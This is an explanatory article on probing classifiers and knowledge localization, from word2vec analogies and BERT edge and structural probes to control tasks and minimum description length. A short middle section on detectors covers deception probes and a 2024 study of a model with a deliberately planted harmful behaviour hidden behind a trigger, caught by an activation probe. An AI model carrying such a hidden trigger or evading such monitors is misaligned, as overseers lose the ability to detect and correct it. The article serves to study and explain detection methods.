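# Probing classifiers and knowledge localization: from computational linguistics to AI safety

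## Reading, locating and changing what a model represents: the basic ideas

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity holds. Knowledge localization is the search for the part of a network that stores or supplies a given piece of information, such as the capital of a country. Both methods developed mostly among researchers who study language. They wanted to know whether networks that could translate or complete sentences had also learned anything like nouns, tenses and syntax. Safety researchers now use closely related methods to look for lying, flag dangerous requests and remove hazardous knowledge from models.

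Probing is useful beyond linguistics partly because nothing in the procedure is specific to grammar. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), tentatively traces the method to two 2015 papers. In both, researchers trained classifiers on word vectors (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties, because this tested the vectors in finer detail than using them in an application could. A year later, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the same method for networks that classify images, and asked in general terms whether a part of the model contains any information about a given factor. For linguists, that factor was a property such as part of speech or sentence length. Later researchers used the method to look for truth, or for whether a model is about to act on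 a hidden instruction. The arithmetic hardly changed, and it is simple enough to do by hand.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all the language models in this history from 2018 onwards are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces about 2.6 million activation values.

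A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds in a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The MLP layer works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a token's activation after two layers is

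h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and A and M are the outputs of attention and the MLP at each layer. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and from those scores into probabilities for the next token.

In these text generators, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole input, and researchers often probe there. The residual stream is a sum, so whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. For the same reason, a vector that a researcher adds enters the computation just as a layer's output would.

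### Training a probe on a frozen model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. She collects several hundred labeled statements, runs the model on each, and saves the activation at one layer and one token. Then she fits a classifier, called a probe, to most of the activations and tests it on the rest. The model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change while she trains the probe. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which should measure something without altering it.

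The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and outputs "true" if the total, w·h + b, is above zero. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters, compared with billions in the model. The weights form a vector w, which defines a direction in the space of activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a flat boundary separating true from false, with the "truth direction" at right angles to it. Researchers can find w in several ways. Logistic regression picks the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability, a support vector machine picks the boundary with the widest gap on either side, and the difference in means requires no fitting.

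Researchers use a weak classifier, such as a linear probe, because a more powerful one might work out the answer itself from raw material in the activations, and they would then learn about the classifier rather than the model. Alain and Bengio tested linear probes on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The error of a probe that had to name the object in a picture fell from 99 percent on the raw image to 31 percent after the last block of layers. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, so the probe improved because the layers had rearranged the information until a linear rule could pick it out. A linear probe's score therefore measures how easily a linear rule can extract a property, so a bad score does not prove that the property is absent.

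### A worked example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, a model's activations have only two numbers. Two true sentences have the activations (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two false ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The true pair averages (3, 2) and the false pair (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference in means, (2, 0), which runs along the first coordinate only. The second coordinate also varies from sentence to sentence, perhaps with length, but it is unrelated to truth. The midpoint between the two averages has a first coordinate of 2, so the probe classifies a sentence as true if its first coordinate is above 2 and false if it is below 2.

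To read a new sentence, the probe computes a score h·w, the dot product of the sentence's activation h and the vector w = (1, 0), which is this direction scaled to length one. A sentence with the activation (2.6, 0.5) scores 2.6, and the probe labels it true.

To erase, the researcher uses the same direction w and subtracts each activation's component along it, leaving h − (h·w)w, which here sets the first coordinate to zero. To steer, she adds a vector to the activation while the model runs. Adding (−2, 0) to the true sentence's activation at (3, 1) moves it to (1, 1), which the probe classifies as false.

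| Sentence | Activation | After erasing | After adding (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| True | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| False | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| False | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 3) |

After erasing, every score is 0, so the probe labels every point false and is right half the time. No other classifier could do better in this toy example, because the true and false points now coincide. In real activations, the classes can still differ after erasure. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, erased gender from word vectors by projecting out differences between class means. Linear classifiers dropped to about 34 percent accuracy, roughly what guessing among three equal classes would give, but a non-linear classifier still reached 81.6 percent. Projecting out the differences makes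 the class averages equal, which defeats linear classifiers (*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact statement and proof) but does not protect against non-linear ones.

In the last column of the table, the two sentences that were already false end up at −1, further out than any sentence in the data. This happens because a steering vector shifts every activation it is applied to, including those that didn't need to change.

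The best direction for reading need not be the best one for steering, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the true sentences are at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and the false ones at (1, 1) and (3, 3). The difference in means is still (2, 0), but the first coordinate no longer separates the classes, because one true and one false sentence share the value 3. The direction (1, −1) separates them perfectly, giving true sentences a score of 2 and false ones a score of 0. But adding (2, 0) to the false sentence at (1, 1) moves it to (3, 1), where a true sentence lies, while adding (1, −1) moves it to (2, 0), which the (1, −1) probe scores as true even though no sentence in the data lies there.

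Something like this happens in real models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took truth directions from statements about cities and added them to the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 models as they classified false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and a logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The scores were much closer in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.58 and 0.55, so the large advantage does not hold for every model. Still, the smaller model's results show that a probe's accuracy does not predict the effect of adding its direction to the activations.

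### What a model holds and what it uses

If the next layer in the first version of the toy model took in only the second coordinate, the probe on the first coordinate would still be right every time. But a researcher could set that coordinate to zero, or add (−2, 0) to every activation, without changing the output. The activations would contain information about truth that the model does not use.

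Being able to read information from a model does not show that the model uses it. Most later disputes about probes concern this distinction. Belinkov attributes the problem to the experimental design, in which researchers train the model on one task and then train the probe on another, without reference to the model's own predictions. He says researchers in early studies largely assumed that the model used the information a probe found.

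Erasing and steering help because they let researchers change something in the model and look for an effect, but neither is conclusive alone. If the output stays the same after an erasure, the model may hold another copy of the information elsewhere. If steering works, the added vector may have changed several things at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on model internals, raises both problems and recommends using probes mainly to generate hypotheses that interventions can then test.

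They make an exception for detectors. A safety filter only has to detect deception, not explain it, so if the activations reliably look different whenever a model deceives, it hardly matters whether the model uses that difference. That seems right, but only if the difference is also reliable outside the training sentences. A difference the model doesn't use may happen to accompany lying in those sentences but not in another setting, and accuracy measured on the original sentences won't show this.

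### Finding a stored fact and changing it

Knowledge localization is the attempt to find which layers or components of a language model supply a piece of information, such as "Canberra" after the prompt "The capital of Australia is". The usual test is again an intervention, in which researchers change or restore the activation at one layer and one token and measure how much the answer changes. Causal tracing is the best-known version. The search rests on the hypothesis that particular information is stored in particular places, and Barez and colleagues cite work from 2021 onwards that pointed to the MLP layers as the store of factual associations. If that is so, changing a few MLP weights should make the model answer "Sydney" without affecting the other information it stores, which is the aim of model editing. An edit lasts because it changes the weights, whereas steering changes activations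 during a run and ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. However, a transformer may hold the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect on the answer may be only a small part of what produces it. Even if the location is correct, an edit there is not guaranteed to work without side effects.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

Safety papers report a probe's AUROC and false positive rate more often than its accuracy. Suppose a deception probe gives three deceptive replies the scores 9, 7 and 4, and four honest replies the scores 6, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each deceptive reply with each honest one gives twelve pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the deceptive reply scores higher. That is true of every pair except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0.

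To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold. At 3.5, the probe flags all three deceptive replies but also one of the four honest replies, a false positive rate of 25 percent. At 6.5, it flags no honest replies but misses one deceptive reply. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing probes but an unreliable predictor of how well a probe will perform in use. If every score rose by 10 because the probe was applied to a new kind of text, the AUROC would still be 0.92, but a threshold of 3.5 would flag all seven replies.

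High AUROC values are not rare. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a model that had a harmful behaviour deliberately hidden behind a trigger. They took the difference between the model's mean activations on two sets of prompts, which answered questions, such as one about doing something dangerous, with yes in one set and no in the other. The resulting direction picked out the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. But misuse is uncommon in ordinary traffic, where the false positive rate matters more than AUROC. With a million harmless conversations and a hundred harmful ones, a false positive rate of 1 percent produces 10,000 false alarms. Even if the probe caught every harmful conversation, about 99 out of 100 alarms would be false.

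## 2013–2019: testing networks for grammar

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a fast method for learning word vectors from raw text. It trains a small network to predict which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The text has no labels marking words as plural, feminine or past tense, but Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between two vectors, often called an offset, captured relations of this kind. In their best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose closest word is "queen", provided the search excludes those three words.

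Suppose "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (1, 2), "king" is (4, 0.5) and "queen" is (4, 2.4). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2), and adding it to "king" gives (4, 2.5), which is close to "queen". This works because both pairs differ in roughly the same way. Steering a model by adding a vector relies on a similar assumption. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on the insides of language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace steering vectors partly to these analogies. They add that researchers had already introduced such methods between 2009 and 2012 with older kinds of word vector, so word2vec popularized the idea but did not originate it.

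The enthusiasm was brief. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that critics soon noted that some interesting properties of word vectors had little to do with the behavior of models that used them. In 2017 Mimno and Thompson found that word frequency heavily influenced the geometry that others had taken to reflect meaning.

Analogy tests also cover only relations that can be written as pairs of words, whereas a classifier can test for any property that has labels. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, complained that researchers were evaluating the many new word vectors on only a few tasks, mainly word similarity, and only in English. Köhn instead trained a linear classifier on vectors for several languages to predict syntactic features, and compared the results with always guessing the most frequent class. Most kinds of vector did about equally well, according to a replication on notebook.community.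 Vectors learned from grammatical links between words did better, especially when the vectors were short. Gupta and colleagues published the other early study of this type the same year.

### Translation systems and sentence vectors

Word vectors were only one component of a language-processing system, but by 2016 researchers had begun to replace entire systems with single networks. An older system might label each word's part of speech, work out the sentence's grammar, and pass the result to further stages, and an engineer could inspect each stage's output. An end-to-end translation network translates a sentence without a separate grammatical stage. Its designers knew how well it translated but not what it had learned about either language.

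Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) therefore asked what syntactic information a translation network learns, and how much. Their network was recurrent: it read a sentence one word at a time, passing a vector forward from each word to the next. They trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties from these vectors. In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues did the same for morphology, the way words change form to mark features such as tense and number. Their probe, a network with one hidden layer, predicted the morphological features of each word. They compared it with guessing the most common label and with a probe on fixed word vectors to see what the translation network had added.

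Other researchers were building encoders that squeeze a whole sentence into one vector, and there the question was what survived. Adi and colleagues (2016) tested for the sentence's length, the words in it and their order. Ettinger and colleagues, also in 2016, tested for particular kinds of semantic information. Conneau and colleagues (2018) then assembled ten tasks, in three groups:

| Group | What the classifier must find from the sentence vector |
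|---|---|
| Surface | the sentence's length; which word from a fixed list it contains |
| Syntax | the depth of its grammatical tree; its top-level phrases; whether someone has swapped two adjacent words |
| Meaning | the tense of the main verb; whether the subject is singular or plural; the same for the object; whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with an odd one; whether someone has reversed two joined clauses |

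Belinkov reports in his review that Conneau and colleagues also estimated how well people do on the tasks, which gave the scores an upper reference point as well as a lower one.

A vector for a whole sentence is hard to interpret, however, because the encoder has already mixed together information from different words. If a probe detects whether the subject is singular or plural, that information may have come from the subject, the verb or clues elsewhere in the sentence. Probing each word's vector avoids some of this ambiguity, and most work on later models used this method.

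### The same idea in computer vision

Alain and Bengio proposed their probes in 2016, at about the same time as the work on sentence vectors, but their purpose was closer to engineering. They wanted to monitor every layer of an image classifier, follow its training and find faults in it. At each layer they fitted the rule softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and converts the results into one probability per class. They kept the rule linear partly so that fitting it could not get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. A poor score is therefore due to the layer rather than an unlucky training run.

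One of their experiments used probes to diagnose a problem that the network's error rate did not reveal. They built an unreasonably deep network of 128 layers to classify handwritten digits, and added a shortcut that carried the input past the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes at each layer showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the same classes as the network itself. They noted that other labels would work too but did not pursue the idea. Using other labels was essential to the linguists' work. Nobody had trained a translation network to name tenses, so a good probe score suggested that the network had learned tense while learning to translate. Later probes for truth and deception follow the linguists in using labels the network was not trained to predict, though many safety papers cite Alain and Bengio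 for the technique.

In the vision paper, Alain and Bengio also suggest, but do not pursue, training a network so that certain layers are useless to linear classifiers. They note that the probe would then no longer be a thermometer, because its readings would feed back into the model.

### Edge probing

In 2018 researchers studying language networks started their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, and Google's BERT became their main subject. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in words hidden from a text and by judging whether one sentence followed another. Unlike the text generators described earlier, it lets each token attend to the words on both sides, so its vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from its vector for "bank" in a sentence about loans. An earlier model, ELMo, produced context-dependent vectors with recurrent layers. Both models improved results on many language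 tasks, and researchers wanted to know what the context had added to the old word vectors.

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a common format for probing tasks. The researchers mark one or two stretches of a sentence, and the probe must supply a label. Given "Mary pushed John", with "pushed" and "Mary" marked, the probe should label Mary as the one who pushes. The probe receives only the vectors for the marked stretches, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the model has already encoded it in those vectors.

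This probe is more powerful than a linear one. It combines the vectors in each stretch of words into a single vector, joins the two results, and passes them through a small two-layer network. Its task is also easier than a working parser's, since the researchers specify which words to consider.

Tenney and colleagues ran the probe on BERT's context-free word vectors and then on a mixture of those vectors and the activations of all BERT's layers. The scores below are F1 scores for BERT-large, the 24-layer version. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

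| Task | Example of a correct label | Word vectors alone | With BERT-large's layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | "atmosphere" is the subject in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Entities | "Disney" is an organization | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
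| Semantic roles | Mary is the pusher | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference | "it" refers to "Disney" | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles | Mary is aware of pushing | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Relations | the pressure caused the burst | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

BERT's scores in the second-to-last column are high on every task, but the word-vector column shows how much of that performance a probe can achieve without context. For example, "brand" is nearly always a noun, and "Disney" is nearly always a company. From such comparisons across four models, Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helped mainly with syntax and less with meaning.

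Relations had the largest gain in the table, an apparent exception, but many of those examples contain a giveaway word such as "caused". When given an unordered list of the words in the sentence, the word-vector probe recovered more than 70 percent of ELMo's improvement. On a harder coreference test, where grammar alone does not determine what a pronoun refers to, BERT-large scored only 61.4 against 53.0 for word vectors, and individual runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s.

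They also tested how far the useful context reached. A probe whose context was limited to the word vectors of one neighbour on each side closed 72 percent of the gap between plain word vectors and ELMo, and one with two neighbours on each side closed 79 percent. Most of what ELMo's context contributed was therefore local, but some came from farther away. With ELMo, the score for naming the grammatical link between two words was only 7 points lower when the words were eight tokens apart than when they were adjacent, while the scores of the neighbour-only probes fell quickly with distance.

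### The order of BERT's layers

Edge probing with all the layers mixed together does not show where in the network a property becomes available. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used the same tasks to measure this in two ways.

Their first measure came from the mixture itself. The probe for each task reads a weighted sum of the layers,

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

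where h₀ is the context-free word vector, γ is an overall scale, and the weights s are positive and add up to 1. The weights are learned along with the probe. If the probe for a task puts most of its weight on layers 14 and 15, those layers are presumably the most useful ones for it. The average layer number, with each layer counted according to its weight, gives a single figure that the paper calls the center of gravity.

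For the second measure they trained a series of probes. The first could read only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top, and the researchers recorded how much the score rose with each added layer. Suppose a probe scores 80 at layer 0, 84 with layer 1 included, 86 with layer 2, still 86 with layer 3, and 88 with layer 4. The gains are 4, 2, 0 and 2, and the "expected layer" is

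(1×4 + 2×2 + 3×0 + 4×2) / (4 + 2 + 0 + 2) = 2.

This is roughly the layer at which a typical example becomes solvable, excluding examples that need no context and those the probe never gets right.

The tasks followed the same order on both measures: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Engineers had arranged the stages of older language-processing systems in much the same order because each stage built on the results of the one before, but BERT's designers had imposed no such order. The tasks also followed the same general order in the 12-layer version of BERT, at about the same relative depths.

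The two measures agree much less about location. For many tasks the biggest gains came within layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can predict from shallow statistics, while hard cases need later layers. That explanation is plausible, but it means that one cannot name a single layer where BERT handles dependencies, because the layer at which most examples become solvable differs from the layers a probe relies on most.

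Meaning was harder to locate than syntax by both measures. The weights for proto-roles and relations were close to uniform across the network, and scores on those tasks kept improving through nearly all the layers. The researchers could not tell whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether the properties are inherently spread out.

The sequence is also an average, and single sentences often depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Probes on later layers identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, and the entity label then changed to an organization, the sports team. Here the semantic role was identified first and helped to settle the entity label, which comes earlier in the average sequence.

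### The structural probe

In edge probing, the probe receives two words and predicts how they are related. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested the stronger hypothesis that the vectors of a sentence contain its entire grammatical tree.

In a dependency tree, every word except the root, which is usually the main verb, is attached to the word it modifies or completes. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively, but it is the chef who has no food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was", and "store" is four steps away. Keeping track of this could help a network that predicts words guess what comes next in the story.

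Counting steps in this way gives every pair of words a tree distance. Words at distance 1 are directly linked, so the distances are enough to rebuild the tree, except for the direction of its links. Hewitt and Manning hypothesized that the distances between the words' vectors match these tree distances once a suitable linear map has removed everything unrelated to syntax.

That map is a matrix B, and it is the only thing the probe learns. For words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, the probe's predicted distance is

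d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

The probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and sums the squares of the resulting numbers. To train B, Hewitt and Manning used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-checked grammatical trees. For each sentence, they summed the gaps |tree distance − d_B²| over all pairs of words and divided by the square of the sentence's length, so that long sentences would not dominate. They reduced this error by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the entries of B in whichever direction lowers it. BERT's weights stayed fixed, and the same B was used for every sentence.

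### Recovering a four-word tree by hand

Take the sentence "Dogs chase small cats". The root is "chase", "dogs" and "cats" both hang from it, and "small" hangs from "cats". Suppose the model gives each word an activation of three numbers:

- dogs: (1, 0, 3)
- chase: (0, 0, 0)
- small: (−1, 1, 2)
- cats: (0, 1, 3)

The third number might record how noun-like a word is. Suppose training produces the matrix B with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which keeps the first two numbers and discards the third. Multiplying by B turns the four words' vectors into (1, 0), (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The difference between "dogs" and "small" is then (2, −1), so their squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

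| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| chase, small | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| small, cats | 1 | 2 | 1 |

To recover the tree, a program finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm for this step. The algorithm starts at any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link to a word that is not yet connected. Starting from "dogs" and using the last column, it links "dogs" to "chase", "chase" to "cats" and "cats" to "small", each at distance 1. These are the three links of the correct tree. The link from "chase" to "cats" passes over the word between them. On the distances before B, the algorithm links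 "dogs" to "cats", "cats" to "small" and "small" to "chase", and only the second link is correct.

The probe recovers the tree even though it overestimates one distance as 5 instead of 3. If each pair is counted in both orders, the training error for the sentence is 2 × 2 / 16, or 0.25. Without B, the error would be 3.25.

A third row in B could remove the remaining error by placing the words at (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The links in the tree are then at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of steps between them. Ordinary distances cannot match every tree. If three words all attach to one verb, for example, each must be one step from the verb and two steps from the other two. With ordinary distances, each pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three words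 at once. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances also worked better in practice.

The links in the tree still have no direction. To find it, they trained a second map so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector, |Bh|², matched the word's depth, the number of steps from the root. In the toy sentence, the same B happens to work for depth too, giving 0 for "chase", 1 for "dogs" and "cats", and 2 for "small". The deeper word in each link depends on the shallower one.

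### Scores against simpler representations

With enough dimensions, a map can easily fit one short sentence, so Hewitt and Manning tested the maps on sentences held out from training. They measured the share of correct links in the recovered tree and how often the probe found the root.

| Representation | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
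| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted toward nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors passed through a random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

Linking every word to the next already gets almost half the links right, because so many English words attach to a neighbour. BERT-large's 82.5 percent should therefore be compared with the best untrained alternative, which scored 59.8 percent, almost 23 points lower. The weak results for word vectors without context also suggest that B can't learn to parse by itself. If it could, it should have done better on these vectors, since they do identify the words.

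The syntactic part of the space was also small. Hewitt and Manning varied the number of rows in B and found that the probe did not improve beyond 64 or 128, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024 numbers. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a 2020 study that extended the probe to a multilingual version of BERT and found that one linear map could recover tree distances in all the languages tested.

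*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a more conventional parser that had the same small number of parameters. The parser got more links right in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, though the structural probe did better on a less common measure. Hewitt and Manning had expected more complex probes to beat theirs. They were testing one strict claim about geometry, which a higher-scoring parser does not refute. The comparison does show that 82.5 percent is not the upper limit on how much grammar one can extract from BERT.

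The claim also covers less than a full grammatical analysis. A distance records that "dogs" and "chase" are linked, but not that "dogs" is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) tried to capture this missing information by also using the angle between words. More fundamentally, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) described it as still unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on heuristics and statistical regularities that usually coincide with it.

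### How researchers read a high score

Suppose a probe correctly identifies the tense of a sentence's main verb 90 percent of the time. Belinkov's review collects the terms researchers of this period would have used to describe such a result, which differ in meaning more than they may seem to. In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues treated a classifier's performance as a stand-in for the quality of the representations, which is mostly a way to rank them. Conneau and colleagues wrote that an encoder stores "readable tense information", a claim about what the vector contains. Ettinger and colleagues wrote of extractability, which also depends on the probe used. Belinkov complains that researchers often used such terms without defining them precisely.

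Low scores were also hard to interpret. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) took low accuracy to suggest that a network does not represent the property. Adi and colleagues drew the same conclusion but added in brackets that the property might be present but not in a useful form. Alain and Bengio's result for raw images shows that the qualified version is safer.

For syntax, researchers often drew a stronger conclusion from a probe's success. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) summarizes the argument as follows: if a syntactic probe performs well on a model's representations, the model implicitly encodes syntax. Researchers kept their probes small to protect this inference. Hewitt's blog post more carefully separates whether a model has learned some phenomenon, which is what people care about, from whether the model encodes it in a form that a particular probe can extract, which is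 what can be tested with a probe.

Hupkes and colleagues made a stronger claim than most. They thought a linear probe reveals features the network itself uses, while a complex probe risks inferring features the network does not use. Tenney, Das and Pavlick made no such claim about their layer-by-layer results, and warned that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

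## 2018–2023: does the model use what a probe finds?

In 2018 Zhang and Bowman probed recurrent networks for parts of speech, using both trained networks and networks with random, untrained weights. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports that the probes did almost equally well on both. An untrained network can't have learned any grammar, but it does pass on a scrambled version of each word's vector, mixed with its neighbours', and a probe with thousands of labeled examples can learn for itself that "the" is a determiner.

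Zhang and Bowman found two signs that this was happening. Probes could identify the words themselves most easily from the untrained networks, and when the probes had fewer examples to learn from, they did clearly better on the trained networks. So training had added something that a probe's accuracy alone didn't show.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang kept the network and changed the task. To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and used that label wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the label "adverb", every "dog" in the text was labeled an adverb. A probe can therefore learn labels that carry over to new sentences but have nothing to do with grammar. It can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and memorizing that word's label, so it has to guess on words that weren't in its training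 data.

A probe could take the same shortcut on the real task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, with 45 possible labels:

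| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on real grammar, and it can also memorize nearly all of the arbitrary labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy. Dropout was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but randomly switching off some of a probe's numbers during training did not reliably help.

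Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for finding the word that each word attaches to in the grammatical tree. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to yourself, to the first word, or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real trees and 93.0 percent on the meaningless ones, so its selectivity was below zero. A simpler probe, which multiplies the two words' activations together through a single matrix, scored 89.0 percent on the real trees with a selectivity of 6.6. After tuning for selectivity, non-linear probes could still reach higher accuracy on the real trees, which suggests that the simple probe misses some of the information about trees. Hewitt and Liang therefore did not conclude that only simple probes are legitimate.

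Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found ELMo's first layer better for parts of speech than its second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first, at 97.2 percent against 96.6. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe may have been more accurate there because it could identify the word more easily. The second layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points above that of an untrained recurrent layer, which scored 96.3 percent, but its selectivity was almost 11 points higher.

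These figures show how well a probe can memorize, but not whether it relied on memorization in the real task. A probe that can memorize 45 arbitrary labels might still use grammatical information when that is easier. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a high score, but not proof that the score is an artefact.

A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. Belinkov's review notes that random labels for words suit word-level properties, but that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different setting. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognizing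 the position. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes had a higher AUROC than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Counting the effort

Hewitt and Liang had to choose the size of each probe by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes the effort a probe needs. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a better probe makes the message shorter. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits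 needed to communicate it.

In the online code, the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. Suppose there are 40 labels of four equally likely kinds. The first ten take 2 bits each. If a probe trained on those ten gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on average, the next ten take 1 bit each. If retraining on all twenty raises this to 0.84, the last twenty take about a quarter of a bit each. The total is 35 bits, compared with 80 if the probe couldn't predict the labels at all. The code is therefore short when a probe can learn the property from few examples.

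The other version sends the probe's weights explicitly and charges for them, using a training method that prunes units the probe can do without. The two versions gave similar results. These are the online figures for ELMo, with a two-hidden-layer probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
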